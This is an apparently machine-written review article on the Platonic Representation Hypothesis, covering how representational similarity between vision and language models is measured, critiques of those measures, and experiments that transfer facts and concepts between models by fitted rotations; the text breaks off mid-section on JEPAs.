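# Research Building on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

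## The hypothesis and the experiment behind it

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that neural networks with different designs and training come to encode the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, even if one has learned only from text and another only from pictures. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) named the idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and ran the experiment that much later work returns to. They conjecture that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

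The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that outside objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, data are the shadows, and a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that a network that gets good enough at modelling either images or text should end up with a model of the reality behind both.

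According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the work began in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers could see that larger networks with more data got better at many tasks, but not why. Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began meeting regularly with Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss how scale affects what happens inside a network. Earlier work had hinted that strong vision networks resemble one another more than weak ones do. Yamini Bansal and colleagues had named this the "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike. The MIT group went further, claiming that the resemblance extends across modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) and that it comes from the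 world the data represent. Two networks with the same training set might be alike only because both have picked up its quirks, but that explanation is much harder to apply to a text network and an image network.

### Comparing two networks

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in stages called layers. Each layer consists of many simple units called artificial neurons, each of which produces one number. The list of numbers from all the neurons in a layer is that layer's representation of the input. One can picture it as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, or as an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point.

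Comparing two networks' lists number by number doesn't work, because one layer may have four times as many neurons as the other. Even when the counts match, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, so the seventh number in one list has no particular connection with the seventh in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that rotating the whole space should not count as a difference either, since this preserves every distance between examples.

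Huh and colleagues therefore compared the relations between inputs. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are within one model is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Rotating both by ninety degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which changes every coordinate but leaves the similarity at 0.6. Researchers can therefore make a table for each model of how similar every input is to every other, and then compare the tables. In an example from Huh and colleagues, if a text model and an image model agree, the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the text model should roughly match the similarity between pictures of an apple and an orange in the image model.

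There are many ways to compare two such tables, and the choice matters a great deal. The 2024 paper relies mainly on the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, which uses a gallery, a fixed set of items that both models encode. For each item, one finds the k closest other items in each model's encoding and counts how many appear in both sets. That count divided by k is the item's score, and the average over all items is the score for the pair of models.

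Suppose the gallery holds seven captioned pictures: a dog, a wolf, a fox, a cat, a bone, a jellyfish and a teapot. Let k be 3. For the dog, the image model's three nearest neighbours are the wolf, the fox and the cat, while the language model, which has only the captions, places the cat, the wolf and the bone nearest. Two neighbours are common to both sets, so the dog scores 2/3. The order within each set makes no difference, and neither do the actual distances. (In a gallery this small, random choice would already give 1/2 on average, so a raw score needs a chance level beside it.)

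Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead uses the whole table of similarities, which is called a kernel. It first subtracts averages, so that each entry shows whether a pair of items is more or less similar than usual. It then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and rescales the sum so that tables differing only by an overall scale factor score exactly 1. The result is much like a correlation coefficient between the tables. Unlike a neighbour score, which depends only on which items are close to each other, CKA also depends on how far apart the model places unrelated items.

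Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours, arguing that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. That is a fair reason, and they report the failed attempt openly. They also varied a hybrid measure between the two and found that the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods shrank. But their evidence is somewhat narrower than their claim, because they define a representation by its full table of similarities and their best evidence concerns only a small part of that table.

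### The experiment with captioned pictures

In the first of the paper's own tests, the authors measured the ability of 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks and compared the models' neighbours on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weak models differed from one another. However, most of the 78 were small networks and many were trained on synthetic images, so the weak models may also have differed more in their training data. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between their representations comes from weakness itself.

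The paper became known for its cross-modal test, which used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The pictures went into vision models of several sizes and five kinds: models trained to classify labelled images, models trained to fill in hidden patches (MAE), models trained to extract features without labels (DINOv2), models trained to match images with text (CLIP), and CLIP models further trained on classification. The captions went into language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Each picture had the same number as its caption, so the test could check whether the 10 pictures nearest to picture 12, for example, had the same numbers as the 10 captions nearest to caption 12 (k = 10).

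For each caption, the authors averaged the vectors of all its tokens, the word pieces a language model reads. The vector of the last token alone had given no strong signal. Nobody knows in advance which layers of a vision model and a language model should match, so the authors computed the score for every pair of layers, one from each model, and kept the highest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that taking the best of many comparisons inflates a score even for unrelated models.

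They then ordered the language models by ability, measured by how well each predicts a sample of web text. The better a language model predicted the text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. More capable vision models also matched language models better. CLIP scored highest, as expected for a model trained on captions, and its score fell after the further training on classification. Models such as DINOv2, which trained without text, also followed the rising trend, and this is more telling than CLIP's result.

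A further comparison added newer language models. Those more closely aligned with DINOv2 also did better on a test of common sense, and the relationship was again roughly linear. On a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed low at first and then climbed steeply as alignment rose. These results support the hypothesis only weakly, because stronger language models are better at most things, and almost any measure that rises with general ability would show a similar pattern.

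The scores are low. The highest that Huh and colleagues mention is 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours are also neighbours of its caption. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured one such pair of models, DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA, on the same kind of data and got 0.135. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment plus noise, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

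### Why networks might converge, and on what

The paper proposes three pressures toward convergence, each in the form of a hypothesis:

- **Many tasks.** Every task and every training example is a constraint that a representation has to satisfy. Fewer representations can serve a thousand tasks than ten, so general-purpose models have less room to differ.
- **Larger models.** If one best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, or something near it. Small networks may each settle on a different poor approximation.
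- **A bias to simple solutions.** A large network could fit the same data in a great many ways, including needlessly complicated ones. Networks tend toward simple fits, and the authors suggest that this tendency grows with size.

The second pressure, greater capacity, depends on the third, a bias toward simple solutions, because larger models can also differ from each other in more ways. Even if the pressures narrow the set of solutions, more than one may remain. The cross-modal experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, since it shows only that alignment scores rise with model ability.

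As for the endpoint, the authors offer one candidate, which they work out for an idealized world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has an image and a text that identify it completely. A learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together in time from those that somebody drew at random. The best possible learner of this type ends up with vectors whose similarity equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two events:

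PMI(a, b) = log ( P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) )

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.01, so they occur together five times as often as they would if they were independent. The model in effect stores a table of how often events occur together, corrected for how common each one is. Neither images nor texts lose any information in this world, so counting over either gives the same table, and a model trained only on images learns the same similarities as one trained only on texts.

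A small study of colour gives the argument some empirical support. The study counted how often colours lie within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately measured the similarities between 20 colour words in two language models. Both methods gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as human perception. The result is neat, but colour is a very convenient subject because pictures and words share few things as directly. The proof also does not strictly cover the language models in the main experiment, which learn by predicting text rather than by sorting pairs, although the paper cites other work suggesting that such models also pick up co-occurrence.

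### Limits that the authors state

The most serious limit is that the proof assumes the inputs carry the same information, which images and text do not. A picture of an apple shows whether the fruit is red or green, which the word "apple" leaves open. Words may never convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to express in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot reach the same representation if their inputs differ fundamentally in content. They suggest a weaker version, in which alignment rises only up to a ceiling that depends on how much information the two inputs share and on each model's capacity. They do not know whether that ceiling matters in practice.

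As a first check, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used a language model to shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths and measured the alignment at each length. Longer captions gave higher scores, as one would expect if missing information lowers the score. This supports the hypothesis, but it also means that some of any gap between two models may come from the captions.

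"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also draws its evidence mostly from vision and language, and reports that the same convergence had not been seen in fields such as robotics. A system built for a narrow purpose, such as predicting the structure of proteins, may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of the world. Some of the resemblance between models may also come from the people who build them, who share hardware and methods and often aim for human-like behaviour.

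### Reception, and three meanings of "the same"

The headline of Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception of Reality* goes further than the paper by making human perception the endpoint, although the main experiment compared machines only with machines. The article itself is more careful and lists the focus on language and image data as a limitation. Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the research community found the idea obvious and the other half found it obviously wrong, and that his group was happy with that response. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago pointed out that a result on one dataset may not carry over to a more unusual one. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who had advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by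 design, while most of what people encounter is hard to translate from one form to the other. He later pursued this objection in a paper with Koepke and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement is about what the hypothesis claims. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, separates a modest reading, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a metaphysical reading about representation and reality. Similar internal structure is not enough to establish the metaphysical reading. Experiments can address only the modest one, and even there "the same" can mean three things.

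Two models can be the same in three increasingly demanding senses. The first is that their similarity scores are high, which the 2024 experiment measured. The second is that a simple function, such as a rotation, can be fitted on some paired examples to map one model's vectors to the other's, and still works on new inputs. The third is that such a map can be found without any pairs. Huh and colleagues had suggested that convergence might make this possible, and Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris turned it into a "strong" hypothesis in 2025. If two models had identical tables of similarities, a rotation would map one exactly onto the other, and a high score and a good map would be equivalent. At a score of 0.16 this equivalence isn't guaranteed, so each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

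## Tests of whether representations are converging

The rising similarity scores of 2024 could partly come from model size. Larger language models usually have more layers and wider ones, with more numbers in each representation. Gröger and colleagues showed that both properties can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common. Because ability, width and depth tend to grow together, a rise in similarity that appears to follow ability may actually be due to size.

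### Chance agreement in wide and deep models

Width mainly affects CKA, the score that compares whole tables of similarities. Suppose two unrelated models each give n inputs random vectors of d numbers. When d is much larger than n, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so each model's table is close to zero everywhere except on the diagonal, which holds each input's similarity to itself. Any two such tables look alike, so CKA is high when it should be near 0. The chance level is on the order of d/n until it nears its limit of 1.

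*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two unrelated sets of random vectors, with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, had a CKA of 0.976. Debiased CKA, a corrected version that leaves out the diagonal, gave 0.001. In the 2024 experiment, the ratio of dimensions to inputs (d/n) ran from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level of CKA was much higher for the widest models than for the narrowest. The neighbour score's chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

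Searching for the best-matching pair of layers tends to give deeper models higher scores by chance. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance results will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They first compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers. Then they reorder the captions at random, so that the pictures no longer match their captions, and repeat the whole computation, search included. Each shuffle applies the same new order to every layer. After many shuffles they have a range of scores that unrelated pairs can reach, and they set a threshold that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

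(observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

and anything below the threshold counts as 0. Suppose a small pair of models has a raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25. Its calibrated score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. A larger pair has a raw CKA of 0.60 but a threshold of 0.50, which gives 0.10/0.50, again 0.20. The apparent advantage of the larger pair was all chance.

The authors applied this to the 2024 set-up, with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. The correlation for a score based on how closely a rotation can fit one model's vectors to the other's fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the models' representations match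 in which items are close but not in how close they are.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" Representation Hypothesis that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, while the reverse doesn't hold. The same pattern appeared between video and language models.

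### Neighbours, trees and distances

CKA and the neighbour score differ both in how much of the gallery they cover and in whether they count the sizes of the similarities. To separate the effects of these differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) added a global measure that, like the neighbour score, ignores sizes. It uses a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

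On the same 204 pairs, the calibrated tree score generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. The paper then gave each shared link or neighbour less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. Under a fairly strict version of this rule, only about 6% of either score remained. A stricter rule can only lower a score, so the more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened. The paper replies to the Aristotelian hypothesis that relational structure (which items are linked to which) converges both locally and globally, and that distances converge much less.

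The part of this reply about global structure looks weak, however. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these links make up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share. The tree score therefore mostly measures agreement on nearest neighbours (k = 1), which probably explains why You and colleagues found that it ranked model pairs almost exactly as the ordinary neighbour score did (a rank correlation of 0.968). The remaining links, which join clusters, agreed more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but their agreement showed no established trend with model size.

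Shi and colleagues also question the finding that CKA's trend disappears. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary substantially. If one takes the best score over all layers and then calibrates it, the layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, even if other layers gave the best score. When that chance level grows faster than the score, calibration can remove or even reverse a trend. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

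| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the authors instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. Two of the families have only three sizes each, so their individual results are weak evidence. Still, the results together are enough to leave global convergence an open question.

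In at least one model family, even the sturdier trend depends on preprocessing. The 2024 protocol cuts off extreme values before comparing vectors. Without that step, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

Shi and colleagues attribute these disputes to disagreement about which test to apply, and arrange the tests by strength in a lattice. At the top, two models must agree on every distance. Lower down, they need only agree on the order of all distances, then on how each item ranks the others, and then on sets of nearest neighbours. Tests that compare trees are on a separate branch below the order of distances. The Platonic claim belongs at the top of the lattice, but its main evidence comes from tests near the bottom. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly argues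 that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore.

Shi and colleagues tested whether real vision and language models order all distances alike and differ only in how they stretch the scale. If so, much of the Platonic claim would survive, since every neighbour would still match even though CKA could be low. But allowing any stretch that preserves order explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit did, so the models disagree about which items are further apart.

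### Larger galleries

The neighbour score's dependence on gallery size is also a weakness. Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 and used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries, but searched for neighbours in increasingly large collections. Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The lower values are still far above chance, but they mean that the two models choose almost entirely different neighbours.

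Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so the test is coarse. If a gallery holds only a few vehicles, a picture of a car and its caption will both have those vehicles as neighbours, because nothing else is closer. In a gallery of millions, the picture's nearest neighbours can be cars photographed from the same angle, while the caption's are captions that name the same make. Both sets are reasonable, but they contain different items. Agreement held steady when k grew with the gallery, at k = n/100, but that test is equally coarse because the neighbourhood always covers 1% of the items (10,000 out of a million).

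Pairs of models from the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large galleries, so the fall isn't automatic. But two sizes of one model share most of their training, which makes high agreement easier. The largest gallery also used captions collected from the web, and vague captions harm only the comparison between images and text. Shi and colleagues reduced this caption problem by using COCO, where people wrote captions for the pictures. When they enlarged the gallery from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical image-text score with k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Pairs of vision models lost agreement much more slowly, and copies of one language model trained from different random starting points lost almost none.

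Shi and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes at least partly from asking a finer question. Koepke and colleagues would probably agree, since they object that the original question was too coarse. They make the same objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis, arguing that with 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, the "local" agreement that remains after calibration is only about broad categories. This seems right, and it removes much of the support for calling the shared structure local.

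Koepke and colleagues also questioned the assumption that each picture has exactly one caption, since many captions can suit one picture and many pictures can suit one caption. They took a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each text, and added the extra items to one side only. Neighbour scores fell even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. We can learn little about the models from this result, because when one side holds a dozen versions of each item, those versions fill up the list of nearest neighbours. The researchers themselves treat the fall as a fault of the score.

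Their study of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, tests more directly whether poor captions explain the gap. A language model wrote descriptions of up to 500 words for each picture. The authors then compared image-text agreement with a ceiling, the agreement between two good vision models given the same pictures. Longer descriptions increased image-text agreement, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement reached 83–92% of the ceiling on CKA, a measure dominated by a few broad directions of variation, but only 51–58% on a rank correlation of all pairwise distances.

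The authors interpret this as shared coarse structure with different fine organisation, but some of their figures fit that interpretation less well. Within single categories, image-text agreement was 77–85% of the ceiling. For category averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 agreement between the least similar pair of vision models. By these measures, the shortfall is similar at both levels. The results more firmly support the conclusion that better captions narrow the gap without closing it.

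### Whether stronger language models still match vision better

The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that language models will keep moving closer to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models under the original set-up. They fitted a line to the 2024 models and checked whether it predicted the alignment of newer and stronger ones. It failed on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, with R² between −1.75 and −0.58, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the newer models' average. Alignment seemed to have levelled off. The old trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. In a gallery of a million items, the trend vanished at k = 10 even for the language models that had shown it with 1,024 items, but it returned at k = n/100.

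In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues answered in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions were at fault. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and measured ability by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation between ability and alignment was 0.46 on the Wikipedia data, which has short, noisy captions, and 0.66 on DOCCI, which has long, detailed ones. Calibration did not change the DOCCI figure. Shortening the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Measuring ability by a science test instead of MMLU gave a correlation of 0.73, while scores on school mathematics had no significant correlation with alignment.

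This is good evidence that the trend did not end with the 2024 models, but it doesn't quite contradict the earlier check. The 21 models include older families such as BLOOMZ, and a correlation across old and new models can be strong even if the newest have levelled off. The study also uses 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so the trend it finds is in coarse agreement. Better captions raised agreement to above 0.3 on DOCCI and COCO for the best pairs, but models of the same modality reached about 0.5.

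### Models of the same modality

Comparisons between models that take the same kind of input don't depend on captions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. The study broke each model's table of image similarities into 50 dimensions, each with high values for some group of images, such as animals or red things. It then measured how well each dimension reappeared in the other models, with a correction based on shuffled images. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with a typical score of 0.84 for repeated analyses of a single model. Untrained networks scored near zero.

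The widely shared dimensions were mostly about meaning. Human raters could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting human similarity judgements and activity in the macaque visual cortex. These results fit the Platonic hypothesis. However, none of the factors tested (model size, performance, architecture, training data and training objective) explained how many shared dimensions a model had. That is hard to reconcile with convergence driven by scale and ability, and with the finding of Huh and colleagues that stronger vision models resemble one another more. The dimensions specific to one model also contributed as much to its table of similarities as the shared ones did.

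In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They found that the trained models' representations were less alike than those of untrained versions with random weights, with an average CKA of 0.612 compared with 0.864. They conclude that transformers, the standard design for language models, start out alike and that training makes them less so.

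However, they used ordinary CKA on only 800 problems, and language models of this size have layers a few thousand numbers wide, so the width effect should be large. It may be larger for untrained networks, if training concentrates the vectors in fewer directions and so lowers their effective dimension. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports a similar case, in which parts of an untrained GPT-2 model and of a larger, trained one had a CKA of 0.98 because the tables had high values on their diagonals.

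The check by Tang and colleagues comes closest to settling the matter. They applied debiased CKA to seven language models on 200 questions and got an average of 0.69, which fell to 0.46 when they reset the same models to random weights. With the correction, trained models are therefore more alike than untrained ones. This suggests that the original ordering was an effect of width, although the check did not reanalyze the same 14 models. Even so, 0.46 is high for untrained networks, and the similarity must come from their shared design and inputs. Among trained models, one small Qwen model was slightly closer to a larger model from a different Qwen generation (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

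The width correction doesn't explain all of Usama and Chang's results. Their untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours than the trained ones, 0.592 against 0.435, and chance accounts for less than 0.01 of either figure. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found the opposite in a small test on one pair of models, where neighbour scores were three to six times higher after training. The results may differ because untrained networks group inputs by surface features, such as a prompt's format or last word, which would matter more for long problems than for the single concepts in the smaller test.

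## Carrying representations from one model to another with paired examples

A high similarity score doesn't show that one model can use another's representation. CKA and the neighbour score ignore rotation, but the later layers of a network depend on particular coordinates, so rotating every vector in a middle layer by ninety degrees would make them produce nonsense. A score also averages over the whole representation, so it can miss a direction that barely affects the distances between inputs but that the output depends on.

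A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's vectors down into a dictionary of simpler features. The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares SAEs from copies of a small language model trained from different random starting points. The features looked the same across copies, but one copy's dictionary scored below zero when used to reconstruct another copy's vectors. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained copies differ by what is essentially a random rotation, and that fitting one rotation per pair of models was enough to make one model's dictionary work on the other.

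### Stitching and the best rotation

The direct test is to feed one network's vectors into another and see whether the second network still works. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 by joining the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer, a method now known as stitching. Bansal and colleagues returned to the method in 2021, and *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) cites both papers as evidence of convergence. However, the connecting layer can do some of the computation itself, so success is stronger evidence when that layer is very simple.

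Moschella and colleagues avoided the need for a map between models by using "relative representations", which describe each input by its similarities to a fixed set of anchor inputs. Two models' descriptions can then match directly, even if their original representations are rotated relative to each other. The method still needs paired examples, because both models must encode the same anchors.

One can also use paired examples to fit the rotation. Suppose model A gives "dog" the vector (1, 0) and "cat" the vector (0, 1), while model B gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise maps both of A's vectors exactly onto B's. The same turn maps A's vector for "wolf", (0.8, 0.6), to (−0.6, 0.8), so one can test the rotation by checking whether B's own vector for "wolf" lies near that point. Real pairs never fit exactly, so the fitted rotation is a compromise. If "dog" needed a turn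 of 80 degrees and "cat" one of 100, the best single turn for vectors of equal length would be 90 degrees.

Finding the rotation that minimizes the total squared distance between paired vectors is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Peter Schönemann solved it in 1966, and *Rotate2Think* (2026) sets out the solution. The method subtracts each model's average vector, then multiplies the two tables of paired vectors to get a matrix M. Singular value decomposition splits M into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation (M = UΣVᵀ). Dropping the stretch leaves the best rotation, UVᵀ. Because the map isn't trained gradually, it has little opportunity to learn the task itself.

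### Swapping facts between language models

In November 2026, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, used such a rotation to move facts between language models. In their example, a recipient model has the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". The experiment then has three steps:

1. **Extract.** Take a second model, the donor, and copy its hidden state (its vector at one layer) at the word "France".
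2. **Rotate and scale.** Convert this vector to the recipient's coordinates.
3. **Swap.** Put the result in place of the recipient's state at "Germany" and let the recipient's remaining layers run.

If the recipient now answers "Paris", the transfer has worked. The design builds on earlier evidence that factual recall resembles a lookup. The early and middle layers build a "key" at the last word piece of the subject, and later layers use it to retrieve the answer from the model's weights.

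The conversion is

z_B = μ_B + s R (z_A − μ_A)

where z_A is the donor's vector, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, R is the Procrustes rotation and s is a single number that matches the overall spread of the two sets of keys. The authors fitted the map for each pair of models on fewer than 5,000 facts.

The experiments covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and each test used only facts that both models could recall. The median transfer accuracy was 41%. Swapping in the recipient's own state for "France" gave a median of only 55%, which is a fairer ceiling than 100%. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. These results are strong evidence that the rotation carries usable information.

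Belonging to the same model family made surprisingly little difference. Transfer into Qwen2.5-7B was 43% from Gemma-2-9B but 37% from the larger Qwen2.5-14B. These comparisons are rough because each pair of models has its own set of shared facts.

More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which can also stretch and shear the space, was significantly worse in 11 of the 20 pairs and better in one. After rescaling, ridge regression was better in four pairs and worse in three, so much of the rotation's advantage seems to come from giving the vectors the right length. The same rotation did worse in 13 pairs with a scale chosen to minimize squared error, which makes vectors too short when the match is imperfect.

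Chaining two rotations, from model A to B and then from B to C, kept a median 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. This would be unlikely if each rotation relied on coincidences specific to one pair of models. Rotating between only the top 256 principal components of each model, the directions in which its keys vary most, kept a median 74% of the accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues use the term "dark memories" for facts that the recipient stores but fails to recall. A rotated donor state recovered 18% of them, compared with 1.1% or less for the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). They suggest that recall can fail because of a poor key even when the knowledge is in the weights. This interpretation requires the donor's state to work only as a key. If the state already carried part of the answer, the recipient could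 answer correctly without retrieving the fact from its own weights.

The experiment replaces one hidden state in a short prompt, and the recipient's own weights do the rest of the computation. Apart from the test of dark memories, it covers only simple facts that both models know. It also required a search for the best pair of layers for each pair of models. The search used validation facts and the reported results come from separate test facts, so it doesn't inflate the 41%. However, the rotation works between selected layers and not necessarily between any two.

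### Rotating words into images

All 12 models in the swap experiment were language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) extended the test to images and compared a different kind of vector, which describes how a model's hidden state affects its output.

For each word, the method finds the direction in which a small push to the hidden state most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that point in the text or later. It uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in an earlier layer changes. Averaging the Jacobian over many texts gives a matrix J. If the model scores a word at its output with the vector u, the word's vector at the earlier layer is Jᵀu. The vectors for all words make up the model's "J-space".

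Across 23 language models from five families, the debiased CKA between J-spaces reached 0.78 in late layers. The output vectors u alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement is present without the Jacobian. The researchers then fitted rotations on 6,000 words and used 300 other words to test whether a rotated vector had the same side effects as the recipient model's own vector. For example, pushing a model toward "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The rank correlation between the side effects was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, about 92% of what the best linear map achieved.

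For images they used Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures and encodes each small patch of a picture as a vector. They took the vector for "elephant" from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, subtracted the vector for "dog" and rotated the result into Qwen3-VL's patch space. When they added the rotated vector to the patches of a dog photograph, Qwen3-VL answered that the picture showed an elephant.

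Adding the rotated vector to one of two side-by-side dog photographs led Qwen3-VL to place the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, averaged over four language models. The rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own vector and 0% with a shuffled rotation. With the rotated vector applied to whole pictures, Qwen3-VL's answers about an object's attributes also fit the new object on 74% of questions, compared with 6% without the vector.

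Some of this effect is probably just a push toward the new word regardless of the image, since the model also named the new object on 26% of blank grey images. Word statistics also account for a good part of it. A rotation fitted to GloVe vectors, which are based on how often words occur together in text, changed the named object on 51% of whole pictures, compared with 87% for the J-space rotation. Qwen3-VL's training also included paired images and text, which could have created the match.

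To remove that last explanation, Murphy and Brostow tested 19 image classifiers trained without text. They fitted one rotation on some of the class names. With that rotation, a language model's vector for a class left out of the fitting raised the odds of that class about twentyfold. Transfer in the other direction also worked. But in log-odds, the language model's vector had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and two-thirds of that effect also went to closely related classes. The agreement is therefore mostly about broad categories, as it was in the large galleries. The classifiers were also not entirely free of the categories of language, because people had chosen and named the 1,000 classes.

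Vision models without such an output, including DINOv2, did not appear to align with language models in J-space at all. This exception matters because some of the best evidence for the hypothesis in 2024 came from DINOv2.

### Why a rotation might be enough

In theory, training to predict words determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map, so two models may differ by stretching and shearing as well as by a rotation. Most current models include a normalization step that rescales each vector to a standard length. Murphy and Brostow show that this step fixes the angles within a model, but it can't make them match the angles in another model.

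In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang studied deep linear networks, a very simple case. They proved that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, leads two such networks with different sizes and data to the same representation up to a rotation. Most equally good solutions do not agree in this way, so the agreement comes from the training method and not from the task alone.

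In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied a more practical family of models, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA trains on pairs of inputs, called views, and learns to give the two views in each pair similar vectors. A second term in the objective keeps the model from giving every input the same vector.

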